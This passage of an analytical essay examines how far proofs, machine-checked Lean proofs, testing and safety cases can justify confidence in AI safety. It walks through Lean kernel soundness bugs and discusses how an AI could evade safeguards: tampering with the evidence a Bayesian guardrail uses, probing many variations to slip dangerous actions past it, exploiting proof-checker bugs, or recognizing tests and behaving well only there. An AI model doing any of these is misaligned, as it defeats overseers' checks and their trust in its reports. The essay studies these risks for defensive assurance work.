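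An example from the 2024 paper shows what can go wrong when the prior excludes the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior probability are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Eventually heads will lead by 20, and the odds in favor of 60% will be more than 3,000 to 1. Later, tails will lead by 20, and the odds will be just as extreme the other way. The posterior will keep swinging forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

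If the data come from a fixed source, the posterior at least concentrates on the listed theories that are closest to the truth. But such a theory can predict a battery's ordinary behavior very well and still be wrong about fires, which rarely appear in the data. Longer lists of theories cause further problems. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) used a standard model that wrongly assumed the random errors were equally large throughout the data. As the sample grew, the posterior favored worse and worse models of increasing complexity.

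*Safety from Honesty* replies mainly by using a very broad set of theories, including anything expressible in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. That makes the set much more likely to contain the true theory. But it spreads the prior more thinly, so the guardrail in Proposition 4.5 needs a smaller α and becomes more cautious. Bengio and colleagues mention partial theories as another possible solution. These would cover only what matters for a particular decision, but nobody has yet proved the bounds for them.

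The forum note's charge of circularity is overstated. The theorem assumes only that one of a set of theories is right, which is easier to justify than the claim that a particular theory is right. An engineer might reasonably be 99% confident that a long list of possible battery faults includes the real one, without knowing which it is. For an AI that gives advice to millions of people, it is much less clear what such a list would contain.

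### Posteriors that nobody can calculate

A computer can easily update the probabilities of 1,024 theories, but not of every possible computer program. One co-author concedes this in a forum post, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, and agrees that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian oracle. The co-author describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

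The proposed solution is to train neural networks to approximate the posterior and to search for plausible theories that predict harm. Improbable theories are hard to find by random sampling. If a theory that predicts harm has a posterior probability of 0.00005, a guardrail that draws 1,000 theories at random from the posterior will miss it about 95% of the time. It would need about 60,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. A network trained to look for such theories could be much faster, but if it found none, that would be weaker evidence that none exist than if a complete search had found none.

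If the network includes a false theory that predicts harm, the guardrail may reject a safe action, but overlooking the true theory is more serious because the guardrail may then accept a dangerous one. *Safety from Honesty* recommends wide safety margins and withholding answers when the approximation is poor. It also argues that ordinary approximation errors give the predictor no incentive to cause harm. This reasonably answers the worry about the predictor's own goals, but another AI could still exploit the errors.

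An AI could tamper with the evidence used to estimate harm. Suppose one theory predicts when fires occur, and another predicts when the alarm system records them. They make the same predictions as long as the alarm works, so the data cannot favor either. If an AI disables the alarm, the data will start to favor the theory about recordings, and later fires may not count as harm. Bengio and colleagues have a good partial answer. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until the first act of tampering. If the theory about real fires also treats tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject that act before it corrupts the data.

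An AI could also search for actions that the guardrail misjudges. Suppose the guardrail wrongly accepts one dangerous action in 10,000. It will almost certainly stop an AI that proposes a single dangerous action by accident, but an AI that can try 100,000 variations should find about ten that get through. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. The 2026 paper's argument does not cover hostile queries, though the paper states that its way of labeling claims should give some protection. Yet a LawZero director calls the predictor "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems", even though some of those systems may be looking for its mistakes.

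## How reliable checked proofs have been

The minimum credence that a guarantee justifies depends partly on how likely its proof is to be wrong. The earlier examples used an illustrative figure of about one in a thousand. Judging by the record, the chance of error is probably higher than that for many proofs that only people have read and lower for some that computers have checked.

### Human proofs and their readers

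In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a written proof is only the start of what makes mathematicians believe a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to students, look for a simpler one and use the theorem in their own work, and someone usually notices a serious mistake along the way. They called this a social process, and doubted that it could work for proofs about computer programs, which are so long and tedious that nobody would want to read them. Even in mathematics, this process reaches only part of the literature. They quoted Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which their colleagues ignored.

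Nobody has good figures on how often published proofs are wrong. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects the available evidence and describes nearly all of it as anecdotal. Ralph Boas, who edited the journal Mathematical Reviews, reportedly said that most new results were true but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". Another mathematician guessed that about 1% of papers had flaws that serious. The guesses differ by a factor of fifty, but they may not refer to the same kinds of error, since a proof can be called wrong because of a gap that an expert can fill in a minute or a mistake that ruins the argument.

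A wrong proof often has a true conclusion. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting the mistakes, and only one paper was beyond repair. If half of all proofs were wrong, but 95% of the theorems with wrong proofs were true anyway, then 97.5% of published theorems would be true. False beliefs can last a long time, though. Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as a prime number in 1644, and Frank Cole did not publish its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, until 1903.

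Mathematicians mostly try to prove statements they already have some reason to believe, which may explain why so many of those statements turn out to be true even when the proof is wrong. The designer of a security system can rely less on intuition, and attackers look for whatever the proof got wrong. According to MIRI, Boldyreva and colleagues considered their 2007 signature scheme, whose proof was faulty, more secure than others of its kind until Hwang and colleagues broke it in 2009. The proof was only four pages long, so length alone does not explain why nobody had noticed the mistake.

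The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Experts announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one part had a gap that took until 2004 and more than 1,000 further pages to fill. On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but none overturned the theorem.

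### What a proof checker leaves to trust

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all of the computer calculations. A formal proof, checked by computer, eventually confirmed the result, but it took about 20 person-years to produce. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that AI systems can now translate proofs into formal ones themselves. One of them produced 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

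Nobody will read 13 million lines, so the proof checker has to check them. People who rely on the checker still have to trust its kernel, the hardware, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and what they meant.

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Its kernel must approve every step, so most of Lean can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through. A bug in the kernel could let one through. A hardware fault could too, but repeating the check on other machines makes this much less likely, as with the primality test.

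Most Lean proofs use only three standard axioms. Hales cites work from 1997 showing how to translate a logic like Lean's into ordinary set theory, with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore imply a contradiction in a system close to the one most mathematicians use. But a proof can add its own axioms. For example, Google DeepMind's Formal Papers project, which uses AI to translate published research into Lean, sometimes assumes a known theorem that nobody has formalized yet. The conclusion then depends on that theorem, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) explains.

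Extra axioms can let Lean prove a contradiction. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a few lines of code that seemed to prove Fermat's theorem. They used a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-character piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition correctly gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on an additional axiom, in effect that compiled code gives the right answers, and anyone who used Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen it.

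Checking that the formal statement matches the intended one is harder, because no program can compare a statement with what someone meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. In this version, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse than this one, which would soon come to light because nobody could prove the statement.

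OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed so. One paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code proves a corollary.

The statement of the finite simple groups theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof works. If a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and a sound checker would reject any proof of it. But if the formal theorem says only that every finite simple group is on the list, the proof would not rule out a definition that added extra groups. The theorem would still be true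 and provable, but weaker than the real one.

Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* contained 27,939 formalized papers on December 5, 2026, and 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reports that 1,109 of them, about 4%, are flagged for a refuted key result. In one paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems assumed that a quantity reaches its minimum, and the AI found a counterexample, a curve that approaches zero forever without reaching it. It then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. The error rate in human mathematics is still unknown. It could be lower than 4%, because the AI may have refuted its own mistranslations, or higher, because it may have missed errors in papers without a flag. According to the *Formal Papers* website, people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

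### The kernel bugs of 2026

For years, people found very few bugs that could make Lean accept a false theorem. Then AI models became good at finding them. On July 22, 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for bug 14484, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug allowed a malicious program running alongside the kernel to get any theorem accepted. Such a program could already interfere in cruder ways, so Lean's developers recommend checking untrusted proofs separately with a tool called comparator. The bug did not affect that procedure.

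Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by one when odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

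In Lean, people can define a new type of object by listing the ways to build one, and one such definition can contain another. The kernel handled these nested definitions by generating an extra definition. If one of the inputs never appeared in the building rules, it dropped out of the generated definition, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could therefore use a malformed expression as that input and derive a contradiction from it. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short one and reported the bug, and Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later.

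Unlike the previous bug, this one could also be exploited to get past comparator, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in its release notes. The disproof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. Nanoda inspected the input that the kernel skipped, but because of an unrelated bug it didn't check the name of a type in one kind of expression, and Kumar's proof used that kind of expression in that input. The developers had fixed nanoda's bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

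Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares independent checkers to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that won't start when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case where one had caught a false theorem that a kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught every one. Nobody had believed a false theorem because of those mistakes, so this is not quite the kind of case Paulson meant, but it does show that the two programs often fail in different places.

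Paulson also criticizes Lean's kernel for doing too much. Some other proof checkers build features such as nested definitions from simpler principles outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot make a false theorem pass. This is a sound argument for keeping the kernel small, but doing so is not a complete remedy. Paulson admits that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle, which he helped create and which works this way.

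Lean's developers chose to add more checkers and to prove some of them correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, as long as the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The proof covers bugs in con-leche's design and flaws in Lean's logic, but a compiler could still turn the verified program into faulty machine code. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into con-ron, a version in the programming language Rust, which has a different compiler. The argument is somewhat circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a kernel bug would matter only if it had affected that particular proof.

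### Two checkers and one in a million

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand. If they fail independently, a flawed proof has one chance in a million of passing both, as with the two separate arguments in the earlier example. The general rule is:

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

But two checkers may share code. Lean4lean also had bug 14576, because its author had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. If a tenth of the first checker's failures come from a flaw that the second shares, the chance that both accept a flawed proof is 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than if their failures were independent.

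A deliberate search is worse still, because someone looking for exploits can combine a bug in one program with a bug in the other, as Kumar's proof did. The one-in-a-thousand figure is then irrelevant, and the outcome depends on whether each checker contains a bug that the searcher can find. Success with one checker also suggests that the searcher is skilled and will probably succeed with the other.

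| Situation | Chance that both checkers accept |
|---|---|
| Accidental flaw, independent checkers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidental flaw, a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Deliberate search, 10% chance of a findable bug in each, independent | 1 in 100 |
| Deliberate search, where finding a bug in one raises the chance for the other to 50% | 1 in 20 |

An AI asked for a proof might look for a bug in the proof checker instead. Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* on December 3 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. This is reassuring about the present, but if the AI writing the proof is the system whose safety is in doubt, the argument can't assume that it will behave well. Using more checkers helps because an exploit has to work against all of them, and Lean's developers now track 36. A proof about the logic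 is still useful because extra checkers can't protect against a flaw in the logic they all implement.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The most demanding test of these methods so far was Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. On November 21, 2026, one day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, with nearly 300,000 theorems.) They had checked four things.

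1. **The statement was right.** Alpöge used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal more than a year earlier, so nobody had written it to suit this proof.
2. **The code compiled.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
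3. **The code proved that statement.** With 17 million lines, a theorem could have the right name but a subtly different meaning. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the official statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. **The proof was valid.** Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it. They worked on an exported copy that contained no executable code, so nothing in Alpöge's files could interfere with them.

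Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the results as they came in on the first day. The proof used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted it after about 28 minutes and con-leche after just over three minutes. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one type of definition in the proof. This is a good way for a checker to fail, since it wasted some time but could not have led anyone to believe a false theorem.

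Hardly anyone had read the proof by then. According to 澎湃科技's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a version in ordinary prose exists, but it is more than 250,000 pages long and Alpöge has not released it. Reading it at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take almost a year and a half. De Millo and his co-authors were right that people would not read proofs like this, but wrong that nobody could then have good reason to believe them. Dozens of people took part in a social process of repeating the checks, comparing the statement and looking for ways the software's output might have been misleading. The mathematician James Maynard said that the ideas would still take time to understand, which is a separate question from whether the theorem is true.

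"Full confidence" can mean a credence just below 1. If one acceptance by the kernel had made the communities certain, they would have had no reason to run the other checkers. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a false proof could have passed every check, including the comparison of statements. The hypothesis might still be true even then, so someone whose credence in it was already 0.95 from the older evidence should put the chance that it is false at 0.0001 × 0.05, or five in a million. The exact figure is a guess, but it is hard to argue for a figure large enough to affect any practical decision.

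### The errors that remain in verified software

Proofs about software rarely have all these advantages. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, and the theorem does not cover decompressing a file that an attacker made in some other way.

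In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), a programmer describes having Claude look for bugs in lean-zip over a weekend. He first removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might give up if it learned that the code was supposed to have no bugs. In more than 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it.

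One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which had no proofs. It used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in the runtime that every Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, but 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2^64. If *n* was 2^64 − 1, the sum came out as 23, so the program reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more than that, overwriting memory it was using for something else.

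A better proof checker would not have caught either bug, because neither contradicted a theorem. Nor would it catch a theorem about an AI system that differs slightly from what the designers intended. Suppose engineers have a credence of 0.0001 that the checkers accepted a bad proof and 0.01 that the formal statement is not the one they meant. For AI-written statements that no expert has examined, 0.01 is probably optimistic, given OpenAI's 38 out of 290. With these numbers, the engineers' credence in the property they care about should be at least 0.9899, before they subtract anything for uncertainty about the physical world. Making the checkers a hundred times more reliable would raise this lower bound by less than 0.0001. Reading the definitions carefully enough to halve the doubt about the statement would raise it by 0.005, about fifty times as much.

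## How much confidence tests and safety cases can justify

Few AI systems have a proof of safety that covers all of their software, so people who rely on these systems need other grounds for confidence. Engineers call such grounds assurance. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of an international standard on vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. The definition does not refer to proof or certainty, and the standard does not specify how to measure that confidence.

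The standard is stricter about the assurance case, the document that sets out those grounds (a safety case is an assurance case about safety). An assurance case must contain a sound argument, meaning a valid one with only true premises. Taken literally, this requirement means that a document with one false premise is not an assurance case. Since a false premise may go unnoticed, people can only be more or less confident that they have an assurance case.

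### What a clean record supports

The simplest evidence short of a proof is a long run of tests without a failure. Suppose a self-driving car has driven a million miles without a dangerous failure, and every mile carries the same small chance of failure, *p*, independent of the other miles. If *p* were exactly one in a million, the car would still have had about a 37% chance of a clean record. So the record is not very surprising even for a car whose failure rate is slightly above a target of one in a million per mile.

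Getting a credence from the record requires a prior. A flat prior spreads credence evenly over every value of *p* from 0 to 1. The probability of *n* clean miles is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so after *n* clean miles the credence in each value of *p* is proportional to that number. Adding up the credence for all values below a limit *q*, and dividing by the total, gives:

credence that *p* is below *q* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n*+1)

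For a limit of one failure in a million miles, the results are:

| Clean miles | Credence that the rate is below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% |
| 2 million | 86% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 4.6 million | 99% |

If the car fails once during the three million miles, the credence is 80% instead of 95%, and the car must drive about 4.7 million miles in all, with no second failure, to bring it back to 95%.

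The flat prior is an odd choice, though. Before the car has driven anywhere, it assigns a 50% chance that the car fails on more than half of all miles, and only a one-in-a-million chance that it meets the target. Another assessor might think that each factor of ten between one in a thousand and one in a billion is equally likely to contain the failure rate. They would start out 50% confident that the rate is below one in a million, and the same million clean miles would raise that to 97%. The first assessor reaches only 63% with the same evidence and the same model of it, so the difference comes from their priors.

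### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Designers of passenger aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued that nobody could show by testing that software was this reliable. Starting from the flat prior, reaching 95% credence that software meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

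Engineers had hoped to avoid this by combining several programs written by separate teams. If each of three programs fails in one hour out of a thousand, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together in one hour out of a billion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs through a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at the level of one in a billion would take about as much testing as measuring the whole system's reliability directly.

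Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in Bayesian terms. With a flat prior, a system that has run for a while without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, just as Laplace's rule gave only even odds for the next 12 trillion zeros of the Riemann function. Someone who wants to be very confident after a feasible amount of testing has to be almost that confident before it starts. Littlewood and Strigini considered other sources of confidence, such as good development practice and experience with similar products, and found none strong enough to supply the confidence that testing could not.

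This argument is decisive for very low failure rates, but testing is still useful. A developer can run three million test conversations with a chatbot, and if none of them reveals a password, that is enough for 95% credence that fewer than one conversation in a million will. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the chatbot is used. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a million would mean 100 leaks a day. To be equally confident of less than one leak a day on average, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a leak.

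### Reasoning from part of a prior

The two assessors of the self-driving car disagreed because each had to choose a complete prior, with a credence for every possible failure rate. Few engineers have opinions that detailed, but an engineer may be able to defend one or two statements, such as "I am 90% confident that this system has no dangerous faults". Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini, Robin Bloomfield and others developed, needs only such statements. It considers every prior consistent with them and reports the most pessimistic result. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) mentions it as a way to estimate a system's long-run survival from confidence that the system has no faults.

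Here is how it works for an engineer with a credence of 0.9 that the car has no dangerous faults, once the car has driven a million clean miles. Let *x* be the probability that a faulty car would have driven them without failing. A faulty car would get through two million with probability *x*², so:

P(next million miles are clean) = (0.9 + 0.1*x*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

The engineer doesn't know *x*, but can look for the value that gives the lowest result. If a faulty car would fail every 100,000 miles, it would almost certainly have failed already, so the result is above 0.9999. If it would fail only once in 10 million miles, it will probably survive the next million too, and the result is 0.991. The lowest result, 0.974, comes from a rate in between, about one failure in 1.4 million miles. A faulty car with that rate has a good chance of passing the test but could still fail soon afterward.

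So the engineer can claim a probability of at least 0.97 for the next million miles, compared with about 0.5 from the flat prior. For the next 10 million miles, the engineer can claim about 0.93, compared with 0.09 from the flat prior. With a credence of only 0.5 that the car has no dangerous faults, the engineer could still claim 0.83 for the next million.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from the credence that the car has no faults, which testing cannot supply. A proof about the software could help justify that credence, so proofs and tests are more useful together than either is alone. For a large language model, though, it would be hard to defend any substantial credence that it has no faults at all. An assessor would have to start from a weaker claim, such as that the failure rate is probably below some small number, and would get a weaker result.

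### When the tests stop resembling use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble the conditions of use. If 1% of the three million clean miles were in snow, the car has driven only 30,000 miles in snow, which supports 95% credence that it fails in fewer than one snowy mile in 10,000. Suppose the company then moves the car to a city where 30% of miles are snowy. Even if the car never fails on a dry road, the same evidence now supports 95% credence in a limit of 30 failures per million miles, which is 30 times weaker than the limit before the move.

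The system can also change after it is tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many companies build products on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. A company that ran a million tests may then be relying on results from a version that is no longer in use.

A model that recognizes tests causes a worse problem, because more testing doesn't help. An assessor might start with three hypotheses: the model is safe (credence 0.90), it is unsafe and would soon show this in tests (0.05), or it is unsafe but recognizes tests and behaves well in them (0.05). A long run of clean tests practically eliminates the second hypothesis. Clean tests were equally likely under the other two, so their ratio stays at 18 to 1. The credence that the model is safe rises to 0.947, and the credence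 that it is deceiving its testers rises from 0.05 to 0.053. Both then stay at those values, however many more tests of the same kind the model passes.

To raise confidence above 0.947, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as records of real use or tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use. Those tests would be stronger evidence than millions of the old ones.

### Arguments that expose their doubts

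An assessor uses a safety case to combine several sorts of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". The main claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on dry roads", rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence.

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for making safety cases more rigorous. In many safety cases, the smaller claims merely suggest the larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. For example, "we have dealt with hazards 1 to 12" does not imply "we have dealt with every hazard". Adding the side claim "there are no other hazards" makes the step deductive, but that claim then needs its own evidence. This moves the doubt from the reasoning, where readers may miss it, into a statement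 that someone can challenge. The conclusion is still uncertain, because the premises are only plausible.

The evidence must also discriminate between a claim and its negation. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures for this, including one by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim. For a claim *c* and evidence *e*, it is

(P(*e* given *c*) − P(*e* given not-*c*)) / (P(*e* given *c*) + P(*e* given not-*c*))

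The safety test from the first section, which safe systems pass with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.3, scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. If unsafe systems pass with probability 0.85, the score falls to about 0.03. If systems always recognize the test, so that safe and unsafe ones pass equally often, the score is 0. The measure depends only on the likelihood ratio, so all it adds to Bayes' rule is a convenient scale from −1 to 1. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually calculate it, but they think it is useful to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, even when the answer is only "low" or "high".

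In one of their examples, a system is reported to have "passed N tests". An unreliable system would also pass N tests eventually if its failures didn't count. The claim has to be that the system passed N tests in succession and that testers observed no other failures. The formula for clean miles has the same weakness. If a company restarts the count after every failure and reports only the last million miles, the result of 63% is meaningless.

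A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim well enough, for example because engineers checked their test equipment only on an older version of the system. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for both kinds and record what they find. One way is to have a different team write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe, which is easier than writing the safety case because it needs only one strong defeater.

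Bloomfield and Rushby propose indefeasibility, a standard from the philosophy of knowledge, for deciding when a developer has done enough. A belief meets this standard when the search for doubts has been thorough and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if the developer knows about them and has consciously accepted them. Indefeasibility has an advantage over a numerical threshold such as "credence above 0.99", which can tempt people to raise the numbers until they pass, because it directs them to look for doubts that would change the conclusion.

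Requiring that no credible doubts remain works less well for doubts that nobody has thought of. A team that searches hard and finds nothing may be in the same position as the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, who overlooked the effect of one form of lithium. A numerical credence can include a rough allowance for such surprises, based on how often similar arguments have failed. Deciding whether a doubt is credible also involves an implicit judgment of how probable it is.

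### Adding up the doubts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in a case of this kind. They used an existing template for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. One part is the claim that if the system enabled a new type of attack, the developer would detect this and take the system offline within seven days. This claim rests on seven components: three smaller claims with their evidence, a side claim for each, and another side claim that the three together are sufficient.

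There are two ways to combine the seven credences. The product method multiplies them, which is correct if the components are independent. The sum of doubts adds up the credence that each component is false and subtracts the total from 1. If every component has the same credence *p*:

- Product: *p*^7
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − *p*)

To be 95% confident in the whole, one needs about 99.3% confidence in each component (*p* = 0.9927 by the first method and 0.9929 by the second). Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult to reach for any of the components. When they tried more modest example figures, including 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three main claims, the product was about 0.2, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0. This argument is one small part of a much larger case. The following table adds a case with 70 components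 for comparison.

| Credence in each | 7 components: product | 7 components: sum of doubts | 70 components: product | 70 components: sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The sum of doubts holds however the components are related, as Edgington proved with matches in a box. Barrett and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that both methods assume independence. If seven components each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true can be anywhere from 0.93, if the doubts don't overlap, to 0.99, if they overlap completely.

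As with a proof, the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails, so a result of 0.2 does not mean that the system is probably dangerous.

Developers could justify more confidence by offering a second argument for the same claim. If the two arguments were independent and each had about a 78% chance of being sound, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was. Developers could also make a weaker claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets a strict safety level might be 99% confident that it meets the next level down.

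To get the individual credences, Barrett and colleagues propose asking several language models to play a panel of experts, who give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. Other people can repeat this procedure, which is an advantage over using human experts. But the estimates may still be poorly calibrated, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

They also found a problem that no panel can solve. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can test in advance for unimagined types of attack. If some doubt remains about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the resulting risk. But this means estimating how likely and harmful those unimagined attacks are.

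### From high credence to "it is safe"

A safety case usually concludes with an unqualified statement, such as "the system is acceptably safe". Two old puzzles in philosophy show why a high credence, even 0.99, is not enough to entitle someone to make that statement.

In the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. A person should therefore have a credence of 0.999 that any particular ticket will lose. If a credence of 0.99 is enough for belief, they should believe of each ticket that it will lose. But they also know that one of the tickets will win, so their beliefs contradict one another.

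The preface paradox, from a 1965 paper by David Makinson, is closer to a safety case. An author has checked every sentence in a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes. This seems modest and sensible, but it means the author also believes that at least one of those sentences is false.

Assurance 2.0 can run into the same problem, because it accepts a claim once the evidence crosses a threshold and then uses the claim as a premise in a deduction. If 50 independent claims are accepted at a credence of 0.99 each, the credence that all of them are true is only about 0.61, even if the deduction is valid. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this mistake by assessing confidence separately, after checking that the argument holds together. They note that a combination of 15 to 25 claims, each held with "high" confidence, may deserve only "medium" confidence.

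Some philosophers respond to the paradoxes by saying that it can be rational to believe each of many statements without believing that they are all true. Others deny that any credence below 1 is enough for belief. Still others think that people should report their credences and stop making flat statements about uncertain matters.

Lotteries also suggest that asserting something outright requires a certain kind of evidence as well as a high credence. Before the draw, it would be odd to tell someone "your ticket will lose", even if the odds were ten million to one. After the draw, it would be fine to say the ticket lost because a newspaper reported it, though newspapers misprint results more often than once in ten million. One plausible explanation is that the odds were the same for every ticket, including the winner, whereas the newspaper would almost certainly have printed a different result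 if this ticket had won. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same distinction when they require discriminating evidence. An engineer who knows only that 999 out of 1,000 similar systems are safe can have a credence of 0.999 that this one is, but it would be misleading to announce "this system is safe" without having examined it.

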